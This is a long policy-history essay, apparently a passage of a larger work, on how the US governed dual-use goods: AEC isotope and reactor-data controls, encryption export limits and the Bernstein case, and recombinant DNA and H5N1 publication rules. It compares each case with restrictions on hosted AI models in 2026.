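A permanent Advisory Committee on Isotope Distribution began work in January 1948. Eight of its 12 members came from universities and hospitals, and the other four from the AEC and its laboratories. One subcommittee considered the use of isotopes in people and another all other uses. The AEC printed the members' names in its reports to Congress, so a refused applicant could at least find out who the advisers were.

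By mid-1948 the AEC had approved 1,700 of 1,742 applications, or nearly 98%. Hospitals had to get proposals past a committee of their own before the AEC would look at them, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AEC's reviewers were lax. The AEC also wanted customers. Inside Science's *A Forgotten Legacy* describes how the AEC advertised the isotopes, sold some of the most popular ones below cost and trained scientists to handle them. Paul Aebersold, who ran the Isotopes Division and promoted its products, was also the advisory committee's secretary. He therefore had duties in both promotion and regulation, a combination that later caused the AEC trouble with reactors.

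### How the controls loosened

The number of shipments grew quickly. The figures in the first two rows below come from AEC reports, including the *Third Semiannual Report* (1948). The five-year totals come from Physics Today's *Isotopes*, and the 1955 total comes from the publisher's summary of Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013).

| Period | Shipments of radioisotopes | Users |
|---|---|---|
| August 1946 to the end of 1947 | Nearly 2,000, including more than 1,600 in 1947 | Nearly 300 institutions in 1947 |
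| August 1946 to June 1948 | 3,136 in the United States and 159 abroad | 236 American institutions and 15 foreign countries |
| First five years | More than 18,900 in the United States and 1,100 abroad | More than 600 American institutions in 46 states |
| By 1955 | Nearly 64,000 | Scientists and physicians; no separate count |

The early counts don't quite agree. The *Third Semiannual Report* gives more than 1,800 shipments for 1947 in one place and more than 1,600 in another, perhaps because the larger number includes some 200 shipments of stable isotopes. The number of institutions is also lower in the second row than in the first, probably because the AEC counted them differently.

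By late 1947 the reactor produced enough of the more important isotopes for the AEC to stop ranking requests for them. The AEC kept tighter control of scarce materials. For example, laboratories could only borrow the rarer stable isotopes.

In 1951 the AEC introduced general authorisations, which let an approved institution file one application a year instead of one for every order. In 1952 it extended them to some routine uses on patients. K. S. Pitzer, its research director, had said the aim was to make radioisotopes "as nearly as possible ordinary items of commerce". The change was sensible for a material that laboratories had learned to handle, but it also meant fewer people outside the institution looked at each use.

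The AEC could still punish a user who ignored the rules. In 1949 it learned that Tracerlab, a private company, had used radioactive iodine in a study on people without the required review. Nobody was hurt, but Aebersold warned the company's president that another violation should end all shipments, which would have put Tracerlab out of business. The president told his staff he would fire anyone who did it again. The AEC had a more effective sanction than most regulators have because it was also the supplier.

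### What the review of uses on patients missed

The subcommittee on human applications had four members in 1948 and did most of its work by post. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution* describes how the subcommittee developed rules from individual cases. In 1949 it discouraged the use of radioisotopes in healthy children, but it would consider important research if no other method would work and the dose was low enough to seem harmless. In normal pregnancies, it opposed any use that did not benefit the patient.

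The subcommittee could revise its decision after the AEC had allocated material. In one case, a researcher wanted to measure children's blood volume with radioactive phosphorus, using up to one microcurie (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram of body weight. Three of the subcommittee's four members agreed, and the AEC allocated the material. The fourth member replied late and raised doubts, so the subcommittee reconsidered. It told the researcher to explain why the study needed children and limited the dose to less than half a microcurie per kilogram.

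The rules were looser for patients who would probably die before any long-term damage appeared. They could receive larger doses for research if three competent physicians at the institution took responsibility, the patient consented, and the isotope was unlikely to cause obvious injury.

In 1953 Clemens Benda, a researcher at the Walter E. Fernald State School in Massachusetts, used this exception for a ten-year-old with a fatal disease of the nervous system. The AEC let him give the child 50 microcuries of radioactive calcium, fifty times what it allowed for other subjects in the study. The school had written to ask parents whether they objected to the research, but the letter did not mention radioactive tracers, and the school treated silence as approval. The child died before the study ended, and the inquiry did not attribute the death to the dose.

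The AEC's rule requiring the patient's consent should have stopped this, but AEC reviewers checked doses much more carefully than consent. Hospitals' own committees did the same, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Local Oversight*. In 1953 the application form at Massachusetts General Hospital had no space for researchers to describe how they would obtain consent. In 1948 Shields Warren, who directed the AEC's biology and medicine division, had advised veterans' hospitals that patients need not sign release slips because he thought the slips would draw "undue and unwholesome attention" to radioisotopes.

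The local committees did useful work on safety. In 1955 a researcher at the University of Michigan proposed giving healthy volunteers more radiation than the permitted maximum. An official in Washington might only have said no, but the university's committee suggested more sensitive detectors, which might allow the same study at a lower dose.

The AEC was slower to review its own laboratories. In 1949 Warren ordered them to send proposals for human use to the subcommittee, and in 1950 the AEC's general manager made them use the same application form as outsiders. The first published regulations, in 1951, still exempted AEC-owned facilities. Contracts and internal instructions governed those facilities, so outsiders could not read their rules as they could read the rules for a university hospital.

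By 1956 the AEC required researchers to tell healthy volunteers the purpose and radiation effects of a study, but its guidance on dying patients no longer mentioned consent. In 1965 it extended the consent requirement to human subjects in general, except when consent was "not feasible" or the researcher judged it to be against the subject's interests, which let researchers decide whether to ask for consent in their own experiments.

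No one can say how many people the isotope experiments harmed because most surviving dose records were too fragmentary for an estimate, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Footnotes*. The review system lasted, and according to NRC's *ACMUI History*, the subcommittee developed into a committee on medical uses of isotopes that still advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

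### The decision to supply foreigners

At first no foreign laboratory could buy American radioisotopes. This happened almost by default, according to *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009). The 1946 Act forbade the export of fissionable material and allowed the distribution of by-products such as radioisotopes, but it did not settle whether foreigners could have them. Groves was willing to supply Britain and Canada, but their orders arrived too late in 1946, and the Army left the decision to the AEC.

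By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research or treatment. An American scientist in Copenhagen reported that European biologists had begun comparing the United States' handling of science to the Soviet Union's. The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, strongly favoured exports.

The commissioners discussed the matter on 5 June but could not agree. None of the isotopes on the proposed list could directly help anyone build a bomb, but foreign scientists would gain experience that might help their countries develop atomic energy, and perhaps radiological weapons. The case for exports was that they would win goodwill, help the United States negotiate for foreign uranium, and produce research that Americans could read. They would also show what foreign scientists were doing, and an AEC memorandum noted that it would be useful to know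 that certain foreigners were "busy with no more mischievous work than radioisotope research".

Lewis Strauss, then one of the five commissioners, opposed the plan. He argued that if the AEC would not send isotopes to Russia, it should not send them abroad at all, because it could not control where they ended up. On 19 August the other four outvoted him. They thought unfriendly countries could use a refusal as propaganda, and they knew Canada's new reactor had just started up and might soon supply the same materials.

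The State Department approved the policy, and Truman announced it on 3 September. The AEC began with about 20 kinds of isotope and attached more conditions than it did for Americans:

- The State Department had to approve the country, which then appointed an agent in the United States to handle its orders.
- The user had to report results every six months and use the material only for the purpose in the application.
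- The laboratory had to admit qualified scientists of any nationality and let them ask about the work.
- Requests from Russia or countries under its control needed the approval of the AEC's general manager.

The rule on visitors promoted openness, but it also gave American intelligence a way into foreign laboratories. Any country that wanted its own atomic programme had to weigh this access against the value of the isotopes.

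By the end of 1948 the AEC had sent 356 isotope shipments abroad, nearly 70% of them to Europe and the United Kingdom. Sweden received 62 and England 58. About 90% were for medical treatment or physiological research. The public list of shipments was incomplete, because from October 1948 the AEC also sent isotopes covertly to British and Canadian atomic installations under a separate technical agreement. It had made only 18 of these covert shipments by August 1949.

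### Norway, Finland and the hearings of 1949

Strauss kept looking for evidence that the majority had been wrong. He asked for a monthly record of every foreign shipment, with its destination and purpose. In December 1948 he voted against sending radioactive phosphorus to Finland, which had signed a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union. The State Department wanted to include Finland to encourage its independence.

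In spring 1949 Strauss found a better case. On 28 April the AEC had sent one millicurie of radioactive iron to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment for research on heat-resistant steel, which might be useful in jet engines. Strauss told his colleagues he thought the shipment broke the Atomic Energy Act. Creager cites evidence that Strauss was also passing information to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

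Hickenlooper was already accusing the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement", and the Joint Committee opened public hearings on 26 May. On 8 June he attacked the shipment to Norway, three shipments to Finland and others to the laboratory of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and outspoken communist. He objected that the Norwegian shipment was for work on steel, although Truman had announced exports mainly for medicine and biology. He also objected that the Act banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards.

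His first complaint was a fair criticism of the announcement, although Truman had said "principally" and the AEC had never ruled out other research. His second complaint depended on treating a radioactive sample as information. Strauss encouraged this in his testimony by talking about the spread of "knowledge" rather than materials. The AEC's lawyer, Joseph Volpe, had already told Strauss that nothing in the Act made the exports illegal, and Strauss then stopped speaking to him, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*. The Commerce Department's case against Fable 5 had a similar weakness because it treated a customer's use of a model as a transfer of the technology.

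When Oppenheimer testified on 13 June, members of Congress repeatedly asked him whether isotopes sent to Europe could reach the Russians and speed up their work on atomic weapons. He answered that isotopes were no more useful for military atomic energy than a shovel. Time's *The Brothers* reported that he spoke for two and a half hours and punched "gaping holes" in Hickenlooper's campaign.

Oppenheimer was right about the shipments, but his comparison was exaggerated. The AEC had acknowledged in its 1947 minutes that experience with isotopes could help other countries develop atomic energy. A more careful answer would have been that the help was small and that Canada could provide it anyway. His scorn also hurt him personally, because Strauss became more hostile to him after the hearing.

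Congress did not stop the exports, and the AEC did not change its policy. But that summer Congress required an FBI clearance for everyone who received an AEC research fellowship, after the agency had given a fellowship to a scientist who had belonged to the Communist Party. The first Soviet bomb test, announced in September, revived suspicion of scientists. It also weakened the argument for withholding isotopes to protect the American monopoly, which no longer existed.

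In 1951 the AEC also let foreigners buy isotopes for industrial use, as Britain and Canada already did. By then foreign users had to report only on request or once a year, according to Physics Today's *Radioactive Isotopes*. The change came too late to win back many customers. Within a year of starting its export programme, Britain was sending more shipments abroad than Oak Ridge. The three governments charged similar prices, so the difference came mostly from shipping costs and American paperwork.

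Strauss was right to worry that the AEC could not follow a sample once it left the country. The embargo he wanted would have made sense if the United States had been the only supplier of something dangerous. But Canada and Britain could supply the same isotopes, so an embargo would have delayed cancer research without keeping much from the Russians. His dissent still had some value, because it obliged the AEC to keep detailed records of foreign shipments, and the hearings made officials defend individual choices in public.

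### Permits to see secret reactor data

A company that wanted to build a reactor needed information more than isotopes, and much of that information was Restricted Data. In the early 1950s the AEC let a few groups of companies study secret reactor technology. After the 1954 Act, it let other firms do the same through access permits.

To get a permit, a company had to explain how it could use the data in its business and agree to protect what it received. Its employees needed security clearances. A basic "L" clearance was enough for data marked Confidential, while Secret data required a fuller investigation, a "Q" clearance and a stronger case for needing the information. The permits covered civilian uses of atomic energy, not the design of weapons.

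The AEC judged the company's reasons and each employee's reliability separately. OpenAI also approves organisations for Daybreak Red, but lets their administrators choose which staff may use the models. The AEC's method protected better against an unreliable employee but took far more time.

Access permits let companies learn whether a reactor project was worth pursuing before they applied to build anything. They also favoured firms that could explain what they needed from documents they had not seen. A large electrical manufacturer with former bomb-project scientists on its staff could do this more easily than a small newcomer.

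### Licences, refusals and appeals

The 1954 Act also replaced the informal supply of nuclear materials with licences. Users needed a licence for radioisotopes, uranium and thorium ore above small quantities, and fissionable material, which the government continued to own. The AEC could ask about an applicant's technical skill, finances, citizenship and character.

The Act barred the AEC from licensing a commercial reactor for a company under foreign control. It also barred any licence that the AEC judged would endanger national security or public health and safety. The rule on foreign control was fairly precise, but the terms "character" and "national security" left officials a lot of discretion.

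Published regulations made the standards easier to find. The appendix on regulations was three pages long in an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report from about 1952, and more than 80 pages long in the AEC's *12th report*, which covers the first half of 1956. Longer rules are not necessarily fairer, but applicants could use them to prepare a case and to point out when the AEC had departed from them.

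The right to challenge a refusal depended on what the AEC had refused. Under the early isotope programme, an applicant could revise and resubmit a proposal, and could in principle sue, but the AEC's account of its procedure mentions no appeal to an independent body. The 1954 Act gave applicants who were refused a licence the same access to hearings and court review as a reactor's opponents.

The Act's section on hearings did not mention access permits. An employee whom the AEC refused to clear could ask for a security hearing like Oppenheimer's, which used secret files. A company that was refused a reactor licence could therefore make the AEC defend its decision before a judge, but an engineer at the same company who was refused clearance might never learn who had called him unreliable.

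## Export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

The Atomic Energy Commission could restrict access to reactor data because government laboratories had produced most of it. The government had no such control over new research on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind modern encryption without having seen any classified material. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, still regarded their technique as classified, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). The agency first tried to influence what researchers published, but the government later had more success controlling what companies exported.

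### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's work to warn that papers on encryption might break arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could survive a prosecution better than a student. The government took no action.

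The government did act against some inventors. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes how George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons and did not mention an appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. A U.S. Congress report on invention secrecy explains that an agency head's opinion was enough for such an order, and that nobody could review it. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy in the Seattle case. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

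Inman also wanted a law on encryption research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no political support, so he turned to voluntary review. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

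The group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish even if the committee sided with the NSA. These rules were public, unlike the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing AI models. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

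By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Review was manageable because only a few dozen researchers worked in the field and published fewer than 100 papers a year. Inman recalled that the review system lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as still in effect, so it may have formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it.

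### Export licences and the 40-bit limit

After the Second World War, governments and armies bought nearly all cryptographic equipment. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the US therefore classed all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose. The State Department ran the munitions list and took the NSA's advice on encryption. Its officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use American products to hide their messages.

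The Commerce Department controlled ordinary dual-use goods by broad category and country, and it considered whether foreigners could buy equivalent goods elsewhere. A munitions licence had to name the product and the actual customer, so officials decided case by case whether a particular buyer, such as a bank in Zurich, could have an American encryption product. Approval took weeks or months, and a manufacturer that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final buyer was. The State Department could refuse a licence even when the bank could easily buy an equivalent product from a European firm.

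No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans would have been expensive and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many Americans therefore got the exportable version.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker with no better method might have to try.

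In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 idle machines to test 100 billion keys an hour. His announcement, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997), reported that he had broken a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in under three and a half hours. The message read "This is why you should use a longer key", according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. The table shows how long his machines would have needed to try every key. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through.

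| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at Goldberg's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 4 × 10²³ years |

Later in 1997, tens of thousands of volunteers pooled their computers over the internet and broke even a 56-bit key in about 250 days (The New York Times, 1997). That much protection might be enough for a company's quarterly results, which only need to stay secret for a day, but it is useless for medical records. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, had recommended at least 75 bits for commercial data and 90 bits for data that had to stay safe for 20 years. An industry group paid for their study, but the volunteers' result supports their recommendation.

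The limit was less foolish than it looks. The NSA's equipment had a fraction of a second to sort out which intercepted messages to record, and even weak encryption would have made that much harder if enough people used it, so the agency had a reason to dislike 40-bit encryption too.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short string from which the original is very hard to recover. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system, and Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he needed an arms export licence for both the program and his academic paper about it. They dropped the claim about the paper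 only after he sued.

In a suit brought by Daniel Bernstein, a federal court in California ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. It then struck down the State Department's licensing rules for encryption exports. Late that year, President Clinton transferred control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which issued its own licensing rules. Bernstein challenged those too and won again in 1997.

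The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court, upheld that ruling by two votes to one in May 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Making them get a licence first was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to obtain permission before speaking. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), such a scheme needs three safeguards:

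- The restraint may last only for a short, specified time.
- A court must be able to review it quickly.
- The censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal inside the department but not to a judge. The only standard was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. Fletcher concluded that officials had "boundless discretion".

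Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because most people who want encryption code want to run it, and few can read it. He was right about the typical user, but Bernstein was a scientist trying to publish, and Fletcher limited her ruling to rules that applied directly to scientific expression. She said that much software is not expressive.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*. The government let him export his textbook on computers and the law without a licence but not his encryption programs. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code mainly performs a function. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, held that source code is protected speech, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider new export rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the outcome of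 such cases generally depended on whether judges saw the code as expressive or functional.

Fletcher's opinion lost its force as precedent on 30 September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Chief Judge Hug, 1999). Two weeks earlier, the administration had announced that it would relax the export rules. The rehearing never took place, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

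### Why the government gave way

The administration also tried to get access to encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let law enforcement obtain a copy of the key. Nearly all the written public comments opposed it, and few people bought it. From 1997 the administration let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover keys. It dropped that condition in September 1998.

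Congress had asked the National Research Council for independent advice, and in 1996 the council's panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) reprints the panel's recommendations that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the country and that export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Opponents of the controls had expected the panel to side with the administration, because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and many were former officials. The clearances also made the panel harder to dismiss than the Public Cryptography Study Group, because nobody could say that it had not seen the secret evidence.

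The computer industry lobbied against the controls too. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* gives an estimate that the controls could cost American companies up to $60 billion in sales by the end of the decade. But some companies kept their complaints quiet. They told the National Research Council that they were at the mercy of the officials who decided on their licences.

Starting in 1996, members of Congress introduced bills, later known as SAFE, to reduce the executive's discretion over encryption exports. Supporters lacked the votes to override a veto, but in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote. On 16 September, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. By acting before Congress did, the administration kept the power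 to change the rules again.

Under the rules of January 2000, key length no longer mattered much. A company could sell a mass-market product abroad after a single government review, and could ship it if 30 days passed without a reply. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the Commerce Department. Officials kept control over sales to the customers they cared about most. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes continued licensing of strong encryption for foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

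The courts probably contributed less to this outcome than the dates suggest. SAN credits Bernstein's first victory with pushing Clinton to transfer encryption controls to the Commerce Department, but the department still required a licence for the same code. The government could also keep enforcing its rules during the appeal, and Fletcher's ruling would not have freed ordinary commercial products, which companies ship in a form that only machines read. The lawsuits mattered most for source code, because the government risked losing in the Supreme Court if it kept fighting.

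Commercial pressure explains more. Customers needed encryption to do business online, and European and Asian companies were ready to sell it to them. European governments had also learned of Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, and wanted better protection from it. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and close partners. The Clinton administration matched this within weeks, although no court had ordered it to. Diffie and Landau, who give much of this account, worked for Sun Microsystems, which had a commercial interest in exports, but the speed of the American response supports their view. The National Research Council, however, warned in *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) that ending the controls would not in itself guarantee American companies foreign sales.

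### What carries over to hosted AI models

An encryption program is much harder to control than a hosted AI model. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press had meanwhile published the source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did nothing. Nobody could recall the copies, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer on the day it received the Commerce Department's order.

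The argument that controls are futile is therefore weaker for a hosted model, but it still applies if foreigners can get a good substitute. Anthropic's tests suggested that they could, since a Chinese model found the same software flaws. The argument applies to an open-weight model much as it did to Zimmermann's program.

Officials' mistakes also do more harm when a model is hosted. People could often still get a copy of an encryption program that the State Department had wrongly restricted, but if officials wrongly shut down a hosted model, every customer loses access until the officials reverse their decision.

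The case for restriction may also be stronger for AI. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the government's main loss was intelligence, whereas a model that writes working attack code can help someone damage a hospital directly. Inman later said that foreigners had adopted encryption more slowly than he had feared, and that today he would want to know how quickly it could protect companies. The export controls may have caused some of that delay, so the slow adoption doesn't prove they were unnecessary.

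Courts have not decided whether operating a model for a customer is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Fletcher's reasoning supports this view, because she relied on people's ability to read source code, and nobody can read billions of parameters that way. A government lawyer could add that a model that breaks into computers is performing a function, whatever form its instructions take.

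But customers of a hosted model only exchange text with it, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create. Fletcher also rejected the idea that speech loses protection because a machine acts on it. Her example was giving a computer spoken commands, which is close to what people now do with AI models. A court might well protect some uses and not others, since this argument is strong for a lawyer drafting a contract but weak for a criminal asking for an exploit.

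Courts could treat a model's operation as speech and still permit licensing. Mark and Scher expect them to allow an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. The June 2026 order would have had trouble meeting the *Freedman* test, because it had no end date and the government did not have to justify it to a judge. But Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, made no free speech claim. In the Pentagon dispute, groups supporting Anthropic argued that forcing Claude to express ideas the company rejects would be compelled speech. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned Anthropic's own public statements, so it did not settle whether Claude's answers are speech.

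## Limits on dangerous biology: scientists, funders and a registry of users

Biologists were already working under limits they had proposed themselves when the NSA asked cryptographers to accept limits on their research. The US government later attached conditions to research grants and created a statutory registry of the people who may hold certain pathogens.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying a gene from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA.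 They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be riskier, such as better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They continued to put off the most dangerous experiments.

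NIH turned this scheme into guidelines, with advice from its new committee, and issued them in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4. NIH could withdraw grants from a university that broke them, but it could not enforce them against companies it did not fund.

Asilomar is good evidence that experts can restrain themselves quickly, before an accident forces them to. But the people who set the limits also wanted to do the experiments, and they discussed how to do the work safely much more than whether to do it. In Bovens's terms, they had no forum to answer to. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. That suggests the precautions were stricter than necessary, although nobody could have known this in 1975.

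### The Cambridge review board

The scientists soon had to explain themselves to the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. After a local weekly newspaper published an exposé, the council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976. At the second hearing, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

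The city manager appointed residents with no stake in the research to the board. In a letter to the council, he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would have set the members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board could ask for laboratory plans, take advice from officials and outsiders, and answer questions from the public.

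The council extended the moratorium for another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board then recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. The council made these proposals law on 7 February 1977, as Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The moratorium had delayed the research at Harvard and MIT by seven months.

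The extra rules were modest. One required safety training for people doing the research, and another required the universities' safety committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine. Technicians would probably be the first to fall ill after an accident, but the scientists at Asilomar had not given them a say. The city's rules were law rather than grant conditions, so they also applied to laboratories that took no federal money.

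The citizens' review changed how people regarded the decision, even though it took months to reach roughly the scientists' own answer. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both admired the board's work. Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". He had much more reason to accept an unwelcome result from a board with no stake in the outcome than from the researchers.

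The experiment also had favourable conditions. The question was narrow, the evidence was public, and a few months' delay did the universities little harm. A citizens' board choosing users for Claude Mythos in April 2026 would have needed secret details of unrepaired software flaws, though it could still have reviewed the selection criteria.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the argument was about who could read research results. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. NIH had funded both projects, and the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

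The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing both papers without key details that somebody might use to make a dangerous virus (CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*). Selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

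The board could only advise, and the editors of *Science* said they would take its advice seriously if the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. Officials spent the winter looking for such a plan but did not find one. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than sharing the details selectively.

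On 30 March the NSABB changed its advice after studying revised manuscripts. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, with some further revision (NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012)). It thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone endanger the public, and it had new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve the monitoring of wild viruses, according to the trade magazine dvm360. The NIH director and the health secretary then accepted the recommendations.

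Both papers came out in full by the end of June. The day before the board announced its new advice, the government introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review risky research on 15 pathogens and toxins (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). The policy moved the decision to an earlier and better stage, because a funder can turn down an experiment more easily than a journal can hide its result.

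### Why nobody could choose the readers

A list of approved readers would have been hard to draw up, although the AEC had run something similar for isotopes and reactor data. The scientists with the best use for the details were those watching for dangerous mutations in countries where H5N1 was spreading, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. A short list of famous Western laboratories would have left many of them out, and including them would have meant listing hundreds of names. Each reader would also have had students and colleagues who needed to know what to look for.

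It was also unclear who had the right to draw up the list. The United States had paid for the work, a Dutch laboratory had done half of it, and Fouchier had started from an Indonesian virus. In 2007 Indonesia had stopped sharing samples because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Countries had agreed on terms for sharing flu viruses only in 2011, and an American list that excluded some of them could have undone the agreement. The NSABB gave the need for international cooperation as one of its reasons for supporting publication.

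American law also made it harder to share the details with approved readers only. The research was unclassified, so anyone could have requested the government's copies under the Freedom of Information Act. Export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, but the exemption would not have covered details they deliberately held back, so sending those details to an approved reader in Hanoi might have required an export licence.

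Finally, no one could have reversed a decision to share a method with the wrong scientist, because the scientist would already have read it. A company that hosts an AI model can cut off a user who turns out to be untrustworthy, so hosting solves a problem that defeated the NSABB's plan. It doesn't settle which countries' defenders deserve access or who should decide, and Anthropic faced both questions with Mythos.

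### The Dutch export licence

The NSABB had no power to stop Fouchier, but the Dutch government did. It told him that European rules on dual-use goods and technology required him to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic scientific research. He first said he would publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in late April 2012.

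Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed the licence. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013 because it found that the exemption for basic research was narrow and that Fouchier's practical aim of making the virus airborne went beyond it. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, since he had received the licence anyway. No higher court decided whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

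Like the Commerce Department in its order against Fable 5, the Dutch government applied a trade law to something its drafters probably had not had in mind. The Dutch procedure was better, because Fouchier could apply for a licence, got an answer within weeks and could have a judge examine the government's reading of the law. But the licence requirement let one government block a paper that health officials in many countries wanted to read.

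### The Select Agent Program

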